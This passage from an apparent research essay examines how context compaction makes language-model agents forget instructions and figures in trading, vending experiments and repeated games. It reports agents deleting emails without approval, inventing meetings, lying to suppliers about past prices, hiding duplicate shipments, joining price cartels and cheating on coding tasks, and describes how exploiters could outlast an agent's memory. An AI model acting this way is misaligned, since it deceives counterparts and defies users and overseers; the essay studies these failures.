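where f is the model together with its instructions for summarising. Between compactions, the machine's state is the summary plus all the text since. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the transitions are random too.

The program could instead write each summary from the full record, which it often still has in storage. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising a record of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. They report that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and other widely used agents therefore build each summary on the previous one. Once a summary omits a fact, later summaries can't recover it unless it comes up again in the new text.

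*RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, protects the original task instructions from this risk. At each compaction, the model writes a handover note for another agent, covering progress, constraints and next steps. The program then combines this note with the original instructions and the agent's latest step. Anything the user adds after those instructions is kept only if the note includes it.

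A summary can also hold information that no selection of old messages contains, such as a running total that appears in no single receipt. It can also take less space. Suppose an agent must remember exactly which of 1,024 known suppliers have cheated it. Recording a tick or a blank for each supplier takes 1,024 bits. If the agent can only keep or drop suppliers' names, at 10 bits each, it may need 10,240 bits. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two sizes can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items.

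### Memory that depends on the question

A program has to write a summary before the agent's later questions are known, so the same summary has to serve all of them. Retrieval selects records after a question comes up, so searches for a supplier's delivery times and its prices can return different records from the same history. The store may hold the full history, but the model can read only a limited amount of it at once.

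The agent must still search for the right records. If a supplier quotes a reasonable price, the agent has no obvious reason to look up its past losses with that supplier. A developer can solve this with a fixed rule, such as requiring the agent to check its account with the supplier before every purchase.

Searches can also return the wrong record. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested search by similarity of meaning on groups of records that had almost the same wording but different values. The search put the right record first only 20% of the time. On a different set, of up to 10,000 made-up drug measurements, a system using this kind of search answered every test question correctly. Records of repeated deals with one supplier may be more like the first set, because only the date and the price differ.

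Looking up records by an exact key, such as a drug's name together with the type of measurement, raised this to 100%. The weak point is turning a question into a key, which succeeded only 80% of the time when Zahn and Chana used unusual wording. They designed the exact-key system, so these results need an independent check.

### A hundred deals, then a summary

Suppose an agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens and each deal takes 2,000. Ignoring the space for instructions and the summary, it can read about 100 deals at once. It loses $1 on every deal with one supplier, although each price looks reasonable. Its rule is to stop dealing with a supplier once it can see losses of $150.

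The agent summarises its history after every 100 deals. One version of the agent writes that it completed 100 orders and that the warehouse is full. Another also writes that it has lost $100 to this supplier so far.

| Deals | Actual loss if the agent continues | Visible loss if the summary omits the total | Visible loss if the summary carries the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
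| 101 | $101 | $1 | $101 |
| 150 | $150 | $50 | $150, so it stops |
| 200 | $200 | $100 | – |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | – |

Without the total, the agent never sees more than $100 of losses and never stops. The total adds only a few tokens to the summary and caps the loss at $150.

A larger window lowers the loss per deal that can escape notice but doesn't eliminate it. With a million tokens, the agent sees 500 deals, so it would stop at deal 150 even without a total. If it lost 25 cents per deal instead, it would see a loss of at most $125 and continue forever. In general, an agent that sees D deals and stops when it sees a loss of L won't stop if it steadily loses less than L/D per deal.

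The supplier can do this by offering the same deal every time, whereas the price patterns that defeated the forgetful buyer had to double in length for each extra price she remembered. The agent responds in the same way to any two histories that produce the same summary, apart from any randomness in the model. If 100 profitable orders and 100 losing ones both become "100 orders completed", the agent can't tell them apart afterwards. Whenever the summary at the end of a stretch matches the one at the start, the same losses can happen again.

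Compaction can also undo the fruit trader's guard against buying back a fruit she has given up. Suppose she can see her last 100 offers and treats a remembered refusal as a reason to refuse again. If the exploiter keeps offering her the apple, she loses 2 cents and then refuses every time. But if she compacts her memory after every 100 offers and the summary records only the fruit she now holds, she forgets all her swaps and refusals at once. She then buys two more fruits before she recognises one, so she loses 2 cents every 100 offers.

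The agent's summary must keep the stopping rule as well as the running total of losses. If it records a loss of $100 but not the instruction to stop at $150, the recorded loss may not affect what the agent does.

### Why a huge number of states gives little protection

When Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service, it produced summaries of about 14,000 bits. Up to 2^14,000 different summaries of that length are possible, and each could be a separate state. The grid that Neyman used to predict a machine with n states needs more than 2^n states of its own, so if every summary were a separate state, the grid would need more than 2^(2^14,000) states.

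However, that threshold applies to an agent that uses all its states to store secret coin tosses. A language-model agent describes its work in its summary, and its decisions may depend on very little of that summary. If it accepts every price below $20, its buying rule has a single state, however long the summary is. An exploiter who knows this rule can charge $19.99 every time and needs no memory.

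The rule may not be hard to discover either, because many people run the same model with the same default instructions. If an exploiter has narrowed a deterministic rule down to 1,000 possibilities, Neyman and Okada's method of following the majority will be wrong at most nine times.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent may act differently in two identical situations. This protects it only if the randomness affects the right decision with the right probabilities, as a fair coin does in matching pennies. An agent that accepts a bad deal with probability 0.95 still loses on 19 deals out of 20 on average. In the 100-deal example, the agent did not lose because it was predicted, so becoming less predictable would only slow its losses.

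### An inbox too large for the window

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, possibly because it had lost an instruction. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the same approach had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

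Nobody was trying to exploit the agent, and the explanation is Yue's own. She had earlier deleted instructions from the agent's files that told it to be proactive, but said she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The database also mentions repeated commands to stop, and losing the first instruction wouldn't by itself explain why the agent continued after those.

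*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on this incident. The researchers asked an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and gave it the same kind of instruction to wait. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, one for each combination of 20 random seeds and five versions of this message.

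The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. Compaction can therefore cause the kind of accident Yue described, although the experiment can't show that it caused hers.

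### How often summaries drop instructions

Three studies have measured how many instructions or decisions survive, with very different results.

| Study | Rules tested | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction at the start of a long history | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 constraints from real coding tasks | At most 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating, first compaction | About 69% |
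| Salle and colleagues | The same rules, tenth compaction | About 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 constraints from real coding sessions | 81% |
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project decisions, one round | 91% |
| Zahn and Chana | The same decisions, three rounds | 46% |

Part of the difference comes from the length of the history. Wang and colleagues mostly used histories of about 100,000 tokens, often made by joining separate conversations on similar topics. When they cut one set of conversations to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. Zahn and Chana used a conversation of only 23,000 characters. The choice of model matters too. Wang and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models, along with methods that don't write a summary, such as keeping only the last five turns, which almost never preserves an instruction from the first turn.

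Salle and colleagues used stronger models on long tasks. In one, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, which barred it from copying the original, using the internet or wrapping its own code around the original. The rules appeared only in the agent's first message, which the summary then replaced. The summary prompt specifically requested constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51.

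On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so small losses add up. If each summary kept each rule 95% of the time, about 40% of the rules would be lost over ten rounds. Some of the measured rise may instead be due to the mix of models, because runs with many compactions may have come mainly from the GPT models, which also dropped more rules each time.

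These losses barely show in the agents' scores. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with windows of about a million tokens that compacted regularly. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can find its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. Their study doesn't show that forgetting the rules caused cheating, because the cheating they saw began before the first compaction.

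The 269 constraints came from 44 sessions in which real users worked with a coding agent. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The exact figures are uncertain, because the total loss was 24.5% instead of 19% when a second model was used to check the same summaries.

Instructions not to do something may be easy to drop because the agent doesn't need them to take its next step, much as Rubinstein's players removed a punishment they never had to use. Most of a trader's safeguards are of this kind, such as "don't buy back what you sold" and "stop at $150".

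### Figures and promises

Summaries lose exact figures as well. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it for 20 of the measurements. It answered eight correctly and said it no longer had the information for the other twelve.

A second test in the same paper produced much worse results with less compression. When the summary was half as long as the original, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered none and Claude Opus answered 80%. At a fifth of the original length, Sonnet 4.5 answered none correctly. These differences suggest that the result depends heavily on the model and the details of the test, so the 40% in the first test is not a reliable estimate for other agents.

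Losing a project decision was harder to notice than losing a measurement. The project decisions Zahn and Chana used all differed from common practice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. After losing one, the model reverted to the usual choice without reporting any gap. An agent that has agreed an unusual price or delivery date could make the same kind of mistake.

Summaries may also fail to preserve lists of items. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the summary would serve only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. After compaction replaced the list with a summary, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of questions wrong in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context window, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard way to store a compact record of a list, would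 have been wrong about a third of the time in the same space. The model's summaries described the kinds of addresses it had seen, such as fake bank pages and sports sites. The test covered only one service and one kind of question, but a trader with a long list of suppliers to avoid could face the same problem.

An agent that forgets its own promise could cheat a counterpart without meaning to. There is less evidence about such promises, because the three studies of instructions and decisions mainly test what people told the agent. In some of its published code, Anthropic instructs the model to include in its summaries any promises made to the user, though it now advises developers to replace the feature that code is for.

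### Keeping the rules out of the summary

Wang and colleagues found that an instruction was more likely to survive if the user called it an important constraint, said that it applied to the whole session, placed it near the end of the history or repeated it. None of these methods was reliable. In one set of conversations, the best combination of wording and summariser preserved 38% of instructions. Repetition stopped helping after about 30 turns.

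Keeping lasting instructions in a separate list worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user and copy any lasting instruction to the list, which the program attached to every summary. The list preserved 90–95% of the instructions. In tests where the main model had to choose between two responses, one of which broke the instruction, adding the list raised the share of correct choices from about 54% to 93–96%. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, the list doesn't grow with the files and web pages the agent reads.

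Keeping the full record in a file may help less. Salle and colleagues saved the whole history before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one set of research tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the file helped agents keep to their rules.

Even an agent that can read an instruction may not follow it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. A developer can avoid relying on the model's memory by enforcing the rule in the surrounding program. If that program adds up the payments and blocks any purchase that would take the loss past $150, the limit holds whatever the summary contains.

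## Language-model agents that trade and play repeatedly

An agent that forgets an instruction loses money only if someone then makes it an offer that the instruction would have ruled out. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. This gave real customers the chance to make such offers.

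In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesalers. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on information such as its balance and expected cash flow.

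Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed trying to outwit it. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. The shop lost money. One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff 25% off when almost all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

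### Forgetting or giving in

Claudius seems to have resumed the discounts because it forgot its decision to end them. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase, but it doesn't report whether Claudius recorded the decision in its notes or checked them before granting the next discount.

Compliance explains more of the losses than limited memory does. Claudius was giving discounts before it ever decided to stop. When customers became enthusiastic about metal cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, and sold them at a loss. Remembering more of its past conversations wouldn't have helped, because it had never looked up the cost. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to agree.

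An experimenter could separate the two causes by showing the agent its own decision immediately before the next customer asks for a discount. If the agent had only forgotten, it should now refuse. If it still agrees, improving its memory won't fix the problem. Anthropic reports no such test. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the lost instruction prevented only some of the unapproved deletions, so forgetting seems to have been only part of the cause.

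Claudius also reported events that had never happened. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. The next day its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had not taken place. The theoretical models in the earlier sections allow an agent to forget past events but not to invent them. An agent that keeps its running total in notes like these could stop too late, or stop dealing with someone who had never cheated it.

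### Better records and a lenient manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and a tool for setting itself reminders. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. The shop improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

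Anthropic counts a new procedure among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the instructions required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. An agent that follows one doesn't need to remember the mistake that prompted it.

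Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Claudius asked for approval each time, so the approvals weren't the result of forgetting the rule. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

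The fall in discounts is hard to attribute to any one change, because Anthropic also wrote stricter prompts and the staff grew tired of asking for deals.

Some employees found that they could tell Claudius what had happened and it would believe them. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, and later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. An exploiter can give such an agent a false account of the past without waiting for it to forget what happened.

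Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system too. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent began with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### A simulated machine with a short window

Researchers can rerun the same month with a longer agent memory in a simulated shop, but not in a real one. Andon Labs had built such a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), before Project Vend began. It gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how many items customers bought at each price.

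At every step, the agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save any amount of information in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a searchable database. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most models had five runs.

The models in this study are now old, but how they failed is relevant to memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually in the same way. The agent read the expected delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, which failed if the goods were due later in the day. Instead of waiting a few hours, the agent decided that something serious had gone wrong and stopped running the business.

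Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed him every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank to one second, even though the goods were there for most of that time. A short memory window should eventually have removed the original mistake, but each new email repeated it and so kept it in the window.

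Agents often didn't use information that was available to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered only after it reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to restock.

In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using the correct format for its tools and, for about 1,300 messages, wrote sentences about advancing to the next day instead. This looks like forgetting, but it may not be. The printed messages are so short that 1,300 of that length would total well under 30,000 tokens. If the rest were similar, the window still contained examples of the correct format throughout.

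### Do breakdowns begin when memory fills?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled with the average day on which it stopped selling.

| Model | Memory full | Sales stop | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
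| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two days is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that the breakdowns don't seem to stem from memory limits.

The table gives only weak support for that conclusion. Its figures do produce the same correlation when recalculated, but leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical for both net worth and units sold, which suggests that its row describes one run instead of five. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full memories cause breakdowns, because a model that does more each day fills its memory sooner and may also run into its first serious problem sooner.

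Backlund and Petersson also designed the comparison to test whether the agents failed because models handle long inputs badly, which is a separate explanation from forgetting. If so, performance should decline as the input grows and stop declining once it reaches 30,000 tokens. Sonnet's sales continued for another 51 days on average, which counts against this explanation.

If forgetting were the cause, the pattern should be different, with sales stopping after the memory fills but with no fixed delay. An agent loses nothing until its memory is full, and may not need what it has lost until weeks later. Seven of the nine models fit this pattern. The table therefore can't rule out forgetting, but it doesn't show that forgetting was the cause, since sales might have stopped late for other reasons.

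The individual runs provide better evidence against forgetting. Deliveries took a few days, while most models took weeks to fill their memory, so an agent that misread a delivery date could usually still see the email containing it.

### More memory and lower scores

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more memory did worse. The agents with less memory did not compensate by using their notes significantly more.

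The game theory in the earlier sections doesn't predict this. A player with a longer window can always ignore the extra rounds, so its best available result against a fixed strategy can't get worse, but a language model may fail to ignore them. Backlund and Petersson attribute the result to models' general tendency to perform worse when they have more text to read.

The finding needs to be tested with more runs, because GPT-4o mini's results varied widely. With the standard 30,000 tokens, two of its five runs ended in a profit and the rest failed early, so one more or one fewer success would change the average considerably. Newer models may also handle long histories better.

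### Suppliers who try to cheat

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* includes some suppliers designed to exploit the agent, which the original simulation did not. These suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, trusted ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. The model produces 60 to 100 million tokens during a run, many times more than any current context window holds, so it has to rely on notes and reminders to recall much of its past.

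In late September 2026 the five highest average balances were:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ended many of the earlier runs. These models also get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

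Agents still forget, and Andon Labs remarks in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models "misremember prices all the time". An agent that can't recall what it paid last month is poorly placed to challenge a supplier who quotes a higher price as the usual one. But Andon Labs makes the remark to explain how it distinguishes errors from lies, and doesn't estimate what misremembered prices cost.

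An agent's final balance doesn't show how much money it lost by forgetting. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for vending businesses, notes that end results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It cites Business Arena, a benchmark that traces gains and losses to particular actions. To measure the loss from forgetting, someone would have to trace the gain or loss from each purchase and check whether the agent could still see the earlier price.

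Some losses clearly have other causes. Futurism quotes Andon Labs' finding that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier, which turned out to have gone out of business, before receiving the order details. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem and spent much of the year suspecting that it was in a test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It came twelfth. It recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a measure of how sales respond to price. This knowledge came from its training, so trimming its history couldn't remove it. But it also treated a supplier's failure as a trap and doubted whether its trading partners were real. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained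 weakly.

### When the agent is the exploiter

Agents in these simulations also make false claims that their suppliers can't check. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

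The new supplier is in a similar position to the buyers who see only a seller's recent record, except that here the seller lacks information about the buyer. The supplier has no record of what the agent paid elsewhere, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a record to expire. The agent's false figures meet Andon Labs' test for a lie, which requires either that the true figure was in the agent's context window or that its reasoning shows it made the number up.

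An agent can use notes to exploit others as well as to protect itself. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote a policy in its notes of hiding this from the supplier. A decision recorded in notes can outlast the conversation in which the agent made it, unlike Claudius's decision to end discounts.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly also face the prisoner's dilemma choice of whether to cooperate. In the arena version of the simulation, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other or agree on prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Memory limits are unlikely to explain this difference, because both models could see that they were competing with the same agents day after day.

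### Repeated games with the whole record in view

Simpler games make it easier to see how a model uses its history. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play ten rounds of two-player, two-action games and gave them the results of all earlier rounds. GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but after a single defection by its opponent it kept defecting, even if the opponent cooperated from then on.

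That is close to grim trigger, and because the model can see all ten rounds, the old defection stays in the text it reads. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that saw only the last three rounds would start cooperating again or keep punishing, as Aumann and Sorin's agents can by looking at their own moves.

GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. When its opponent alternated between the options, GPT-4 failed to alternate with it. It could predict the alternation when asked, and it began to alternate too when the researchers had it predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The opponent's cycle was two rounds long and fully in view, so a longer memory would not have helped.

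### Do language models have circular preferences?

The price agreements and discounts above don't form money pumps. Those also require circular preferences, and it's not obvious that language models have them.

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for them with Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to improve their decks. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, they described a state of the game and asked GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 which card it would rather have from each pair in the set. Both models were good enough at the game to choose correctly nearly always when one card was strictly better than the other.

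GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When Lucassen and colleagues showed a model one of its cycles and asked whether to change its preferences to remove the cycle, GPT-4 always chose to do so, across six versions of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

Counting cycles can exaggerate how inconsistent a model is. Suppose a model ranks six cards consistently, except that it prefers the worst card to the best. That one reversal creates 15 cycles, because a cycle can pass through any one or more of the four cards in between. Lucassen and colleagues considered using the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle, but rejected this measure as too hard to compute. It is manageable for six cards, since there are only 720 possible rankings to compare with the model's answers.

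GPT-4's willingness to remove a cycle might protect it less than it seems to, because an exploiter wouldn't point the cycle out. Lucassen and colleagues also didn't ask the model to choose between the cards again afterwards, so its answer may not have changed its later choices, just as Claudius kept offering discounts after announcing it would stop.

More recent evidence suggests that cycles are becoming rare. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes. More capable models had fewer circular preferences among sets of three outcomes, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models.

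A low rate of circular preferences doesn't guarantee safety, because an exploiter can search for them. A hundred goods make 161,700 sets of three, so if 1% of these were circular, he would have more than 1,600 loops to choose from. Many might be useless to him, though, because a model that is almost indifferent between two outcomes may choose either one depending on the wording of the question. An agent that barely prefers a banana to an apple also won't pay much to swap, and neither study asked the models to pay.

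### The missing experiment

None of these studies led an agent through a cycle designed to be longer than its memory. Project Vend and the vending simulations involve repeated trades and limited memory, but no counterpart who times offers to exploit that limit. The tests for circular preferences involve no trading.

An experimenter could combine the two. Suppose an agent can read only its last 30,000 tokens, keeps no notes, and has shown that it will pay for each of three swaps that form a loop. If each swap takes 2,000 tokens, adding 14,000 tokens of unrelated work after each of the first two would push the first swap out of view before the third offer. The experimenter would then repeat the trades with one added line recording what the agent gave up in the first swap and how much money it had at the time.

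Adding this line would be a cleaner test than doubling the window, because a longer history might change the agent's behaviour in other ways, as it may have done with GPT-4o mini. If the agent buys back its original good only when the line is missing, forgetting caused the loss. If it buys the good back either way, the agent would need a rule against the purchase or a program that blocks it.
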